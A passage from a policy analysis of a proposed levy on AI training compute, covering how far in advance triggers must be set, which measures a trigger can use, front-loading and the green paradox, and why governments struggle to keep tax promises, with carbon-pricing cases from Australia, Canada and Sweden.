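The table applies this to a hypothetical danger level of 10^28 FLOP, about 20 times the compute used for Grok 4. It uses fivefold growth except in the last column, which also accounts for better algorithms.

| Policy lag | Growth in frontier compute | Largest run when work must start | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5-fold | 6.7 × 10^27 | 2-fold |
| 6 months | 2.2-fold | 4.5 × 10^27 | 3.9-fold |
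| 12 months | 5-fold | 2 × 10^27 | 15-fold |
| 18 months | 11-fold | 9 × 10^26 | 58-fold |
| 24 months | 25-fold | 4 × 10^26 | 225-fold |
| 38 months | 163-fold | 6 × 10^25 | 5,300-fold |

If a levy takes 24 months to introduce, legislators should start when the largest training run reaches 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a level Grok 4 has already passed. If it takes 38 months, as the European carbon market did from proposal to launch, they should have started before the first 10^26 FLOP model appeared in February 2025.

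The margins in the third column are optimistic because they are calculated with D fixed. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a dangerous ability by a factor of three each year, the trigger must be set below today's danger level by the factor in the last column. An 18-month lag then requires a 58-fold margin instead of an 11-fold one.

When officials measure a training run's compute also matters. A run like GPT-4's lasts about three months, during which frontier compute grows by about half, and a trigger that counts finished runs can't respond until that time has passed. A law could instead require developers to register a run's estimated compute before starting it.

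### What a law passed in advance saves

If a legislature passes the levy before the trigger is reached, the months it spends debating don't add to the delay afterwards. Using the European timings, a government that has passed its law but prepared nothing still needs 14 months after the trigger, which requires a margin of 6.5-fold instead of 163-fold. If officials already collect the levy at a low rate and can raise it with three months' notice, the margin shrinks to 1.5-fold.

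A small margin is valuable because nobody knows where the danger begins. Suppose it begins at D, which is equally likely to fall in any fivefold stretch between 10^27 and 10^29 FLOP. A low trigger makes companies pay long before there is any danger, but a high one may start the levy too late.

| Trigger (FLOP) | Chance the levy is late, 3-month lag | Average months in force before the danger, if in time | Chance the levy is late, 24-month lag |
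|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 9 percent | 16 | 70 percent |
| 3 × 10^27 | 33 percent | 12 | 94 percent |
| 10^28 | 59 percent | 7 | 100 percent |

The third column is for the 3-month lag. With a 24-month lag, cutting the chance of being late to 9 percent would require a trigger of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which the frontier has already passed. A government that still has to legislate therefore cannot wait for better evidence about D, but one with a working levy can wait a while if it accepts a modest risk of being late.

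### A response time that shrinks

A margin that is large enough today can become too small as chips accumulate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies this problem for a treaty rather than a levy, in which two countries agree to pause frontier AI and each watches the other for secret progress. In the paper's example, if the trailing country broke the agreement at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it broke the agreement two years later, it would need only 5.7 months, because compute keeps growing during the pause while the leader's models stay the same.

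The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to justify the agreement after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth making. These dates depend on the payoffs assumed for each country, but the direction of the effect depends only on the stock of chips growing.

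A levy on training but not on chips has the same weakness. Suppose a company would need 12 months to train a dangerous model with all the chips it owns, and the number it owns doubles every six months, the growth rate in Gan's model. If it waits a year, it will have four times as many chips and the run will take three months. Tax officials who need six months to investigate an unregistered run and respond would catch the 12-month run before it finished, but not the three-month one. They would have to work faster every year, or the law would have to lower the trigger as chips accumulate.

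Triggers that activate only when danger is close may also backfire, according to Gan's paper. In its simulations with an unrestrained foreign follower, two rules that mostly slow the leading country's laboratories late in AI development make those laboratories safer but raise the risk for the world, because the follower can catch up just when models are most dangerous. Requiring laboratories to devote a fixed minimum share of compute to safety spreads the delay more evenly.

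### What a trigger can measure

Casar's bill ties its tax to the unemployment rate, which government statisticians publish every month and no AI company controls. Everyone could therefore agree on whether the condition had been met, an advantage that a levy against catastrophic risk would lack. The unemployment rate is still an imperfect trigger. An ordinary recession would raise the tax even if AI had displaced nobody, and AI could displace many people without raising unemployment if they quickly found worse jobs.

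For dangerous AI, training compute is the closest thing to such a number, but it has become less closely linked to a model's ability. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to an essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff. By 2025, the compute used to train models to reason was growing tenfold every three to five months, from a small base. The score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent after reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

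A model's abilities can also improve after training ends. A model that can search the web, run programs and work through a coding tool such as Claude Code can do much more than the same model in a chat window, but these tools don't add to its training FLOP. A compute trigger can therefore miss a dangerous model. It can also activate for a very large model that turns out to be harmless, perhaps because the developer trained it badly.

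Legislators can correct for steady algorithmic progress by lowering the trigger each year, which at the recent pace would mean cutting it by two thirds annually. Such a schedule would not account for a sudden jump like the arrival of reasoning models.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from late 2024, defends compute as a first filter. Developers would test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities, and only the test results would lead to restrictions. Testing every model regardless of size would burden start-ups with expensive tests of models that almost certainly pose no such danger. Other filters, such as the number of users, are available only after release. A levy could likewise use compute to determine whose models need testing, and the test results to determine when the full rate begins. Transformer also mentions that versions of California's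 safety bill SB 1047 addressed small but capable models by covering any model about as capable as one above the threshold.

Benchmark scores come closer to measuring ability. A law could use an index that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and raise the levy when the best model passes a certain score. But a company could avoid the increase by submitting a weakened version of its model or keeping its best model in-house. The levy is also likely to rise unnecessarily at times, because a model can have a high average score across mathematics and coding without being able to help build a weapon.

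Outside assessors can consider all this evidence, including tests of unreleased models and what staff say about them, but they are slower and will disagree with each other. A company facing a charge of billions of dollars will challenge an unfavourable assessment in court, and frontier compute grows 2.2-fold during every six months of litigation. The law could require companies to pay during an appeal and refund the money if they win.

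The balance of errors depends on whether one measure or both must activate the levy. If compute and a benchmark each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20 percent of safe ones, independently, a levy that either can activate misses 4 percent of dangerous models and wrongly applies to 36 percent of safe ones. A levy that requires both misses 36 percent and wrongly applies to 4 percent. Letting either measure activate the levy looks better because a government can refund a levy but cannot undo a catastrophe, unless the rate is so high that false alarms would do serious damage. The two measures also miss partly different models. A benchmark run properly can still detect a dangerous model that a new training method has kept below the compute threshold, and a company that cheats on the benchmark still leaves a record of its chips.

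### Taxing deployment and limiting research

A blog post by felipecalerof proposes separate instruments for job losses and catastrophic risk. For job losses, it suggests a "capability-gated" tax on running models, with a higher rate for more capable ones. The post argues that weaker models tend to help workers while stronger ones tend to replace them, so a flat token tax would discourage too much helpful use.

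That reasoning may be wrong, and felipecalerof would wait for evidence. If job losses depend on the amount of AI that customers use rather than on its capability, a flat tax would be better, and if few people lose their jobs, neither tax would be needed. Regulators would also have trouble ranking models by ability, and a high rate would push companies to run open models on their own computers. The proposal is designed for the labour market and, like a token tax, would affect training only through revenue.

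For catastrophic risk, the post relies on the cap and progressive tax on each company's research compute described earlier. To measure research compute, officials could subtract the compute a company uses to serve customers from all the compute it owns, then check the result against the company's records. Compute used for failed runs and synthetic data would count. The tax would start only above a threshold, to spare small companies, and officials would have to treat related companies as one so that a laboratory could not split itself up to stay below it. A company could qualify for a higher cap with an approved safety case, a documented argument that it can manage the risks of going faster.

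This is one of the few proposed designs that a government could use as a levy against catastrophic risk, but its cap restrains only the companies that reach it. Those behind can catch up, and the post acknowledges that having more laboratories at the frontier would make some risks worse.

Because officials are slow, felipecalerof suggests automatic circuit-breakers that tighten the limits when a measurement passes a set value. For AI that speeds up its own development, the measurements might include how much more productive AI makes researchers and the share of their compute that laboratories devote to using AI in their own research. Alternatively, legislators could schedule increasingly strict limits in advance, which would apply unless officials overrode them.

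The post's argument for building this system early is that a weak version now would make a stronger one politically easier later. Its argument against is that a government with the power to slow AI may use it when another tool would work better. That risk is mainly a reason not to give officials broad discretion. A levy whose rate follows a published formula gives them less room for misuse, but it also makes a badly chosen trigger harder for them to correct.

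### Using the existing tax system

Taxes may be quicker to put in place than other forms of regulation. Faivre and Cen point out that companies already know how to file tax returns and governments already know how to audit them, so an AI tax need not wait for a new regulator. In the United States, the Senate can also pass tax laws through budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster.

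The administrative argument is strong for taxes on electricity or receipts, as Virginia showed, but weaker for a levy on training, because tax offices have never counted FLOP. They do have some experience with research computing. The American tax credit for research covers payments for the use of computers in research, so some companies already record that spending separately, and a levy could use the same records. A company would have a reason to report more research compute for the credit and less for the levy, and tax officials could check one claim against the other. Limiting the credit to eligible research computing is hard, however. In October a bipartisan group of House members asked the Treasury to examine reports that companies were claiming it for data-centre costs. Wyden's draft would deny the credit for data-centre investments, which would remove part of this check.

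Reconciliation avoids a filibuster, so Democrats could pass an excise in 2027 without any Republican votes. President Trump could still veto it, and an override would take two thirds of each chamber. Akin lists a reversal by Trump as one possible route to a tax, noting that the president is willing to cross party lines for positions with political appeal.

Under the Byrd rule, senators can also object to provisions in a reconciliation bill that do not change spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A levy that stays at zero until a trigger is met is vulnerable to that objection, as are a cap on training runs and a duty to report them. A low rate that starts immediately and rises on a schedule would have a much better chance of surviving. If the US government can pass a levy only through reconciliation, this favours starting with a low rate over waiting for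 a trigger.

The advantage does not extend to Europe, where EU-level taxes need the agreement of every member state. The Commission proposed a carbon and energy tax in 1992, but the member states never adopted it. Emissions trading succeeded partly because, as an environmental measure, it needed only a qualified majority.

### Acting through the executive

The executive can act much faster than a legislature. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department published its first broad restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, and all of them took effect within two weeks. The compute used for frontier training grows by only about 6 percent in two weeks.

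This speed does not make a levy unnecessary, because the executive can restrict exports but cannot tax them. The American constitution gives the power to tax to Congress and forbids taxes on exports. Export controls also apply to chips, models and knowledge that go to foreigners, so they are an awkward way to restrain an American company training a model at home. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog raises a similar problem for pacing rules in general, arguing that agencies have only the powers Congress has given them and that no current law explicitly mentions training runs or limits on capability. The commenter also thinks a new law would take too long.

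If a warning came before the levy was ready, an executive order might still delay a particular release or shipment for a few months. Near the danger threshold, a limit is probably better than a price anyway. But an order that stretches an old law may not survive a court challenge, so it would be risky for a government to rely on one instead of preparing a levy.

### Writing a bad tax base into law

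A levy designed in a hurry may tax the wrong thing for years. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent* (2026) that even a low tax on gross revenue could, combined with other taxes, take more than all of some data centres' profits. Because a revenue tax ignores costs, it takes a larger share of profit from companies with low margins. At a 3 percent rate, a data centre with revenue of $100 million would pay $3 million, which is 60 percent of a $5 million profit but 7.5 percent of a $40 million profit. Operators might recover some of this over time by raising prices, but the tax would still favour the most profitable companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

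Wyden's draft also covers real-estate investment trusts, companies that own property and avoid corporate tax by paying most of their income to shareholders. The Cato Institute objects that trusts whose shares trade mainly on a stock exchange could keep this treatment for large data centres, while private trusts would lose it.

These objections are about a tax meant to raise revenue, but a levy on training could go wrong in similar ways. If a legislature taxed only final training runs because they are easy to count, laboratories would move their work into distillation and synthetic data, then lobby to keep those activities untaxed. Broadening the levy later would require a new law, with its own policy lag.

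Starting a levy at a low rate limits the harm from early mistakes. The European carbon market began with a three-year trial phase, which gave officials audited emissions figures to use in setting the next limit. A levy of 1 or 2 percent on research and training compute would delay frontier development by only a few days and would show officials how companies classify their work.

An expiry date can force legislators to revisit the tax base. Virginia's tax ends on 30 June 2028, two years after it began. For a levy against catastrophic risk, two years is too long between reviews, and automatic expiry is too dangerous because the levy would lapse if the legislature deadlocked. Yearly reviews would suit the pace of training better, with the levy continuing unless legislators voted to change it.

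## How the promise of a future levy changes behaviour now

A levy can change what companies do before anyone pays it. If a government announces in 2027 that it will tax training compute from 2029, companies have two years to look for ways to reduce what they will owe, or to finish their training before the tax starts. How strongly they respond depends on whether they believe the government will impose the tax.

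### Preparing to owe less

Suppose a laboratory plans a $1 billion training run for the first year of a 50 percent levy, and its researchers could develop a method that needs 30 percent less compute. The method would save $300 million in computing costs with or without the levy. It would also cut the tax from $500 million to $350 million, saving another $150 million. The laboratory should therefore be willing to spend up to $450 million to develop it, instead of $300 million. If the laboratory gives the levy a 40 percent chance of taking effect, the expected tax saving is $60 million and the most it should spend is $360 million.

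Doubt about whether a levy will take effect weakens the incentive in the same way a lower rate would. If companies see a 40 percent chance that a promised levy of 50 percent will take effect, it gives them the same incentive as a certain levy of 20 percent. To match the incentive of a certain 50 percent levy, the government would have to promise 125 percent, which companies would probably believe even less.

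This early work is a good reason to announce a carbon tax rate in advance, but it is mostly a drawback with a compute levy, because more efficient methods also bring dangerous models closer. Companies can also prepare in safer ways. If the law exempts safety research, laboratories can start hiring safety researchers before the levy begins, and if the levy covers all compute, investors can plan fewer data centres. A government that wants these responses has to announce the exemptions and the tax base along with the rate.

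### Moving runs forward

Front-loading means moving a training run or a chip purchase forward to escape a levy. It pays when going early costs less than the tax. If compute per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, a run costs 22 percent more when a laboratory does it six months early. That is well below 50 percent, so a run planned for six months after the start of a 50 percent levy moves forward. With a levy at rate r, front-loading pays for runs planned within

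t = ln(1 + r) / ln(1.49)

years of the start date. For a 50 percent levy, t is about one year.

This probably overstates the effect, because laboratories care about how capable the finished model is, and an early run also misses out on better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run done six months early needs 73 percent more compute to reach the same capability and costs 2.1 times as much. A 50 percent levy would then bring forward only the runs planned for roughly its first three months.

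| Levy | Months of runs that move forward, counting hardware only | Counting algorithms as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 10 percent | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| 50 percent, with a 40 percent chance of taking effect | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 50 percent | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 percent | 20.9 | 5.6 |

The true figures may lie between the two columns, since a model that arrives early also starts earning money early.

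Scarcity changes this calculation. At the rate H100 rental prices rose between January and late October 2026, a laboratory that rented six months early would have paid about a sixth less rather than 22 percent more. While prices are rising that fast, renting early saves money even without a levy.

A shortage of chips also limits how many training runs can be moved ahead of the levy. At fivefold annual growth, a frontier run planned for six months after the levy starts needs 2.2 times as much compute as the largest run on the start date, and nobody has that many chips idle. If every laboratory tried to train before the deadline, they would mostly bid up the price of renting chips. A laboratory with its own data centres can more easily give more of its chips to training before the deadline and more to customers afterwards, and a levy on training alone encourages this.

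Front-loading does the most harm when the levy starts shortly before the first dangerous model is due to be trained. If a 100 percent levy begins two months before that run, a laboratory that can find the chips will hurry to train the model before the levy starts. A levy that should have delayed the model by 3 to 5 months then brings it forward by two months. If the levy starts two years before the dangerous run, laboratories bring forward only harmless runs. This is a good argument for starting early, and it does not depend on climate economics. It is also a reason not to postpone an announced start date, because every postponement gives laboratories another chance to train untaxed.

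Lawmakers can reduce front-loading by taxing every run that begins after they publish the bill, even if the law passes months later. They can also start with a low rate and raise it in small steps. If the rate climbs from 10 to 30 percent over a year, the increase adds 18 percent to what a laboratory pays for compute, but hardware progress in a normal year cuts the untaxed price by a third. Waiting is still cheaper, so the laboratory has no reason to hurry. A levy that jumps from zero to its full rate when a trigger activates encourages companies to train sooner if they can see the trigger coming.

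### The green paradox

Climate economists call a related problem the green paradox, a name that comes from Hans-Werner Sinn. In *Public policies against global warming*, Sinn (2008) worked out when a carbon tax makes the owners of oil and coal extract them sooner.

Suppose an oil owner can make a profit of $50 on a barrel today or $81 in ten years. At 5 percent interest the two are worth the same. The government now announces a tax of $30 a barrel, starting in ten years. Waiting would then bring only $51, which is worth about $32 today, so the owner pumps the oil now. Other owners do the same, the price falls, and people burn more oil in the years before the tax than they would have without the announcement.

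A tax that starts at once and grows at the rate of interest gives the owner no reason to extract sooner. If the tax is $10 a barrel today and $16 in ten years, the owner keeps $40 now or $65 later, which are again worth the same. Extraction moves forward only if the tax per barrel grows faster than the rate of interest. Edenhofer and Kalkuhl, in *When Do Increasing Carbon Taxes Accelerate Global Warming?*, emphasise that this condition is specific: the tax has to rise faster than the owners' own discount rate.

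A tax set as a percentage of the price has to rise much less to speed up extraction. In Sinn's model, it does so when the tax rate's yearly growth exceeds the discount rate multiplied by the share of extraction costs in the price. For crude oil in 2006, that share was about 15 percent. With a discount rate of 6 percent, a 20 percent tax would speed up extraction if it rose above about 20.2 percent the next year.

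*Is there a Green Paradox?* (2010) gives less reason to worry that the prospect of a future tax will raise emissions now. Governments cannot commit to a tax rate in the distant future, so a high tax today mostly works as expected and lowers near-term emissions. If today's tax is high enough, near-term emissions fall whatever fuel owners believe about later rates. Even a tax path that raises emissions at first may be worthwhile, because more fuel may stay in the ground permanently.

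Sinn's mechanism does not apply directly to chips. An oil owner can sell barrels this year that it would otherwise have sold next year, but a data centre owner cannot sell next year's computing hours early, and hours that go unsold are lost. Front-loading of compute therefore comes from the buyers. The closest parallel to oil would be a levy on buying chips rather than using them. Companies would stock up before the deadline and then train untaxed for years, which would also add to any hardware overhang. Chinese technology companies similarly stocked up on Nvidia chips in 2023, before American export controls tightened. A levy on use is harder to escape by stockpiling.

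### Evidence from fossil fuels

The best evidence for the green paradox comes from the Waxman-Markey bill, which Congress debated in 2009 and 2010 but which never became law. It would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and cut them by 83 percent by 2050. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, compared daily oil prices with a prediction market in which people bet on whether the bill would pass. When the bill's odds rose, oil futures prices fell, and they fell more for delivery in two years than for delivery the next month. They estimate that passing the bill would have raised the world's current oil consumption by 2 percent, and that the debate alone led people to burn about one extra day's worth of oil.

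Cheap oil might have made the bill more popular, which would produce the same pattern. Norman and Schlenker address this by looking at days when committee meetings scheduled well in advance sharply moved the bill's odds. The effect was larger on those days.

But prices can fall without emissions rising. In November 1990 the United States passed a law capping sulphur dioxide from a group of coal-fired power stations from 1995. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf studied the years before the cap took effect in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (2012) and summarised the results in VoxEU. Coal prices fell by about 9 percent, as the theory predicts, but the power stations as a group did not burn more coal. Most were already running near capacity or had long contracts for their fuel. Only those that bought much of their coal on the open market increased their use.

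Studies of investment have produced conflicting results. *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* (Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti, 2023) found that climate policies reduced investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5 percent between 2015 and 2019, which suggests that companies cut back early when they expect demand to fall. *Burn now or never?* (Adolfsen, Heissel and colleagues) compared about a hundred fossil fuel companies by how much their managers talked about climate change. After the Paris Agreement of 2015, companies whose managers talked about it a lot invested 30 to 40 percent more relative to the others, mostly in extraction.

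Adolfsen and colleagues argue that the other study was wrong to compare oil companies with the rest of the economy. Oil prices dropped around the time of the Paris Agreement, which hurt oil companies and helped almost everyone else. The criticism is fair, but their own result shows only that some fossil fuel companies invested more than others. The industry as a whole could still have cut back, so both findings may be right.

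Early cuts in investment could outweigh the green paradox. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Coal phase-out* (2018) describes simulations in which investors start leaving coal power ten years before a carbon price begins, because a new plant would no longer have time to pay for itself. Emissions fall by 5 to 20 percent before the carbon price takes effect. Oil producers pump more, but this effect is smaller. The study acknowledges that the result depends on investors believing the government. *The Green Paradox and Learning-by-Doing in the Renewable Energy Sector* adds that a future tax can also lower emissions early through clean energy that gets cheaper with use, but compute has no such harmless substitute.

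The sulphur case is probably the closest parallel to a compute levy. Data centres are as busy as those power stations were, and the leading laboratories also rely on long contracts, so announcing a levy should affect prices more than the total amount of training. The coal simulations are relevant to a levy on all compute, because investors can cut back on new data centres as soon as they believe the levy is coming. A credible announcement could then achieve some of what an early start would. This would not work for a levy on frontier runs, because such a levy has little useful effect until companies have to pay it.

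### Why a government might break its promise

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained why even a well-meaning government has trouble keeping such promises. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, so the government says it will never build dams to protect houses there. People know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the best choice, so they build anyway, and the government then builds the dams. The government chose sensibly at each moment but ended up worse off than if it had been unable to change its mind. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott the Nobel Prize (2004) noted that it affects many kinds of policy, including tax rates.

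For a levy, let x be what companies do before it starts, r the promised rate and S(x, r) the benefit to society. A government that sets r in advance looks at

∂S/∂r + (∂S/∂x) × (dx/dr)

where dx/dr is how much the promise changes early behaviour. When the start date arrives, x is in the past and only ∂S/∂r still counts. If the government promised a high rate mainly to change x, it now prefers a lower one.

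*Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Mash, Helm and Hepburn, 2003) applies the problem of time inconsistency to carbon taxes. A government promises a high carbon tax so that companies will invest in clean technology. Once they have invested, it can cut the tax to lower energy prices or win an election. Companies expect this, so they don't invest.

How much the problem affects a compute levy depends on the tax base. A levy on all compute is vulnerable because investors will have decided what to build before it starts, and a government worried about AI prices or about China could then easily drop it. A government that promised a low rate to attract data centres might also be tempted to raise it once they are built and cannot move, and investors who fear this will build fewer.

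When a levy on frontier runs starts, most of its effect is still to come. If dangerous models are close, ∂S/∂r is large by itself, so the government has a reason to keep its promise even though x is settled. The bigger threats to such a levy are a change of government, lobbying and a shrinking lead over rivals.

AI companies' own promises have already faced a similar test. In an August 2026 letter, quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of pledges from 2023 and 2025 to stop development under certain conditions, which he argued had now been met. OpenAI declared that a new model had reached its critical threshold and locked the model down, but according to Zvi it had no interest in an extended pause. Anthropic later postponed a training run by six weeks. The pledges were voluntary and let the companies judge when the conditions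 applied, whereas a tax law would at least leave that judgment to someone else.

### Making the promise credible

The simplest remedy is to write the whole rate schedule into law. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice when a government broke them. They also suggested that changes to tax and monetary rules should take effect only after two years, which would leave politicians little to gain from a sudden reversal. A government that learns of a new danger from AI cannot wait two years to raise the rate, so a law could apply the delay only to cuts and let increases start at once. A later legislature could still repeal the delay, but it would have to do so openly.

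A government can also give the decision to an independent agency, as many countries do with interest rates. Mash and colleagues propose an environmental policymaker modelled on a conservative central banker, who cares more about the goal than the government does and so is not tempted to cut the tax. Helm, Hepburn and Mash (2003) also draw on monetary policy for an institutional solution in *Credible carbon policy*. In the United States, where the power to tax belongs to Congress, it is safer for Congress to set the formula and the agency to measure the inputs.

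A firm commitment encourages private investment but makes it harder to respond to new information, as Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski (2012) point out in *Credible commitment in carbon policy*. Jakob and Brunner's *Optimal Commitment Under Uncertainty* shows that committing to a fixed emissions target is not the best policy when the damage from climate change is uncertain, and it examines rules for adjusting the target. The ability to adjust matters more for AI than for carbon, because governments know less about the danger and are likely to learn faster. A government would do better to commit to a formula that ties the levy's rate to published test results than to commit to a fixed rate.

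Brunner and colleagues also suggest giving investors a financial stake in the policy. If companies own emission permits that stay valid for years, a repeal makes the permits worthless, so their owners will fight it. Compute permits could give their owners the same reason to defend the policy, but a laboratory could save its permits and use them all on one huge run just when models become dangerous. Permits that expire after a year would prevent this, though their owners would have much less to lose from a repeal.

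A government can instead sign contracts that pay companies if the rate falls. Suppose a steelmaker builds a plant that avoids a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, expecting a carbon price of $100 a tonne. If the price drops to $40, the government pays the steelmaker the $60 difference on each tonne, or $60 million a year. The contract protects the steelmaker's investment from a fall in the price, and the government loses money if it breaks its promise. For compute, the obvious version would pay laboratories to train with fewer FLOP, which would weaken the levy. Contracts make more sense for companies that a levy depends on, such as auditors and makers of equipment that measures how chips are used.

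Finally, a government can promise the revenue to voters, so that a repeal costs them money. Canada tried this with carbon.

### Three carbon prices

Australia, Canada and Sweden protected their carbon prices in different ways, with very different results.

| Country | Start | Rate per tonne of carbon dioxide | Protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | July 2012 | A$23, then A$24.15 | Rates in law, advisory agency, tax cuts for households | Repealed in July 2014 |
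| Canada (consumers) | April 2019 | C$20, rising to C$80 | Published schedule to 2030, rebates to households | Set to zero in April 2025 |
| Sweden | 1991 | 250 kronor, rising to about 1,500 by 2025 | Part of a wider tax reform, lower rates for industry | Still in force after more than three decades |

Australia's carbon price had several of the recommended protections. The law fixed the price for three years, after which a trading scheme was to take over, and an independent authority advised on future emissions limits. But Tony Abbott won the 2013 election on a promise to scrap the price, and Parliament did so in July 2014. The authority could only advise, so it could not stop the repeal. Households had received their compensation mainly through income tax cuts, which they kept when the carbon price ended, so voting against it did not put that compensation at risk.

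Canada tied the money to the charge much more closely. The federal government returned about 90 percent of the proceeds to households in regular payments and published a schedule that would raise the price to C$170 in 2030. It began to retreat from that schedule in October 2023, when it exempted heating oil for three years. Mark Carney, the new prime minister, whose Liberal Party had created the consumer charge, set the rate to zero from 1 April 2025, the day it was due to rise to C$95. The rebates stopped soon afterwards. The prospect of losing them had not been enough to save a charge that people noticed whenever they bought petrol.

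Canada kept its separate carbon price for large industrial plants, which is encouraging for a compute levy because a levy on frontier training would also fall on few companies, and few voters would see it on a bill. But those companies are rich, and they have more reason to fight the levy than any single voter has to defend it. Canada has also used contracts, such as a state investment fund's agreement in December 2023 to buy carbon credits from a company called Entropy for 15 years, at an initial C$86.50 a tonne. A contract like that binds the government even after an election, but it protects one project and not the carbon price itself.

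Sweden's carbon tax survived without rebates or an independent agency. It began as part of a reform that also cut income taxes, and industry paid a much lower rate until 2018. Governments of the left and the right both raised it. But Sweden has cut its separate energy tax on petrol and diesel since 2022, which has given drivers some relief. The carbon tax also rose slowly, by an average of about 5.4 percent a year. A compute levy that started at 10 percent and grew at that pace would be less than 12 percent three years later. Sweden shows that a tax can last if it starts low and rises gradually, but AI may develop too quickly for a compute levy to do the same.

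Three cases are too few to show which protections work, but they suggest that legal devices are weaker than assumed in the economic models, because a new majority can usually undo them. They also suggest that it matters a great deal who sees the cost.

### What an early levy does to politics

A government's ability to raise a levy when danger is close may depend on what it did years earlier. The AI Futures Project gives several political reasons to begin with moderate measures, though it is discussing pacing rules rather than a levy. Officials would learn how to run a stricter system, and the precedent would make later action easier. A government that plans to wait for the Automated Coder milestone may also change its mind before then, or still be arguing about whether the milestone has arrived when more dangerous ones have passed.

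If part of a levy's revenue pays for safety research, auditors or job programmes, the people who receive it have a reason to defend the levy, which could give it support that other rules lack. Canada's experience suggests that small payments to everyone create little support. Larger payments to organised groups might create more, though the three carbon cases do not test this.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have burdened companies with pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety tests. Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for mandatory testing, with a government power to block dangerous models. He would leave tougher measures until the danger calls for them,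 but prepare now to bring them in quickly. Anthropic would have to pay a levy, which is a reason for some scepticism about its advice on timing. Still, this view differs fairly little in practice from the AI Futures Project's. A levy of 1 or 2 percent, meant mostly to get the measuring system working, fits both.

The main political risk of starting early is a backlash. After Australia repealed its carbon tax, no government there brought back an economy-wide carbon price in the following decade. If a new government celebrated repealing a compute levy, the repeal could likewise become a lasting argument against any restraint on AI.

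In the earlier example with invented numbers, tests had an 80 percent chance of revealing the danger, the government had a 70 percent chance of acting in time, and the option of waiting was worth 9.5. If experience with a small levy raised the chance of action to 80 percent, the option would be worth about 1.4 more. If a backlash lowered the chance to 60 percent, it would be worth about 1.4 less. A small levy has almost no direct effect on risk, so the case for it depends largely on which of these changes is more likely. It also depends on the levy costing less than 1.4, which is plausible at a rate of 1 or 2 percent.

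Dependence on a levy's revenue could also make a government reluctant to limit compute. Suppose the levy raises $10 billion a year, which the government spends on schools. If tests then show that models are close to a dangerous threshold, a cap that halves taxable compute would cut revenue by $5 billion, giving finance ministers a reason to doubt the tests. But the same dependence would make the levy harder to repeal, so a government that avoids it loses some protection against repeal. One compromise is to spend the money on things that can be cut without much harm, such as paying down debt, or on safety research, which would probably have other supporters in an emergency.

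An early levy can also reduce public trust. If there is a 10 percent chance that dangerous models arrive within five years, then nine times out of ten the people who called for the levy will look wrong. Voters may ignore the next warning, even if the original estimate was sound. People keep paying for fire insurance after years without a fire, but the premium is small and nobody told them to expect a fire soon. Governments can limit the loss of trust by stating the odds when they introduce the levy and by keeping it low until the evidence gets stronger.
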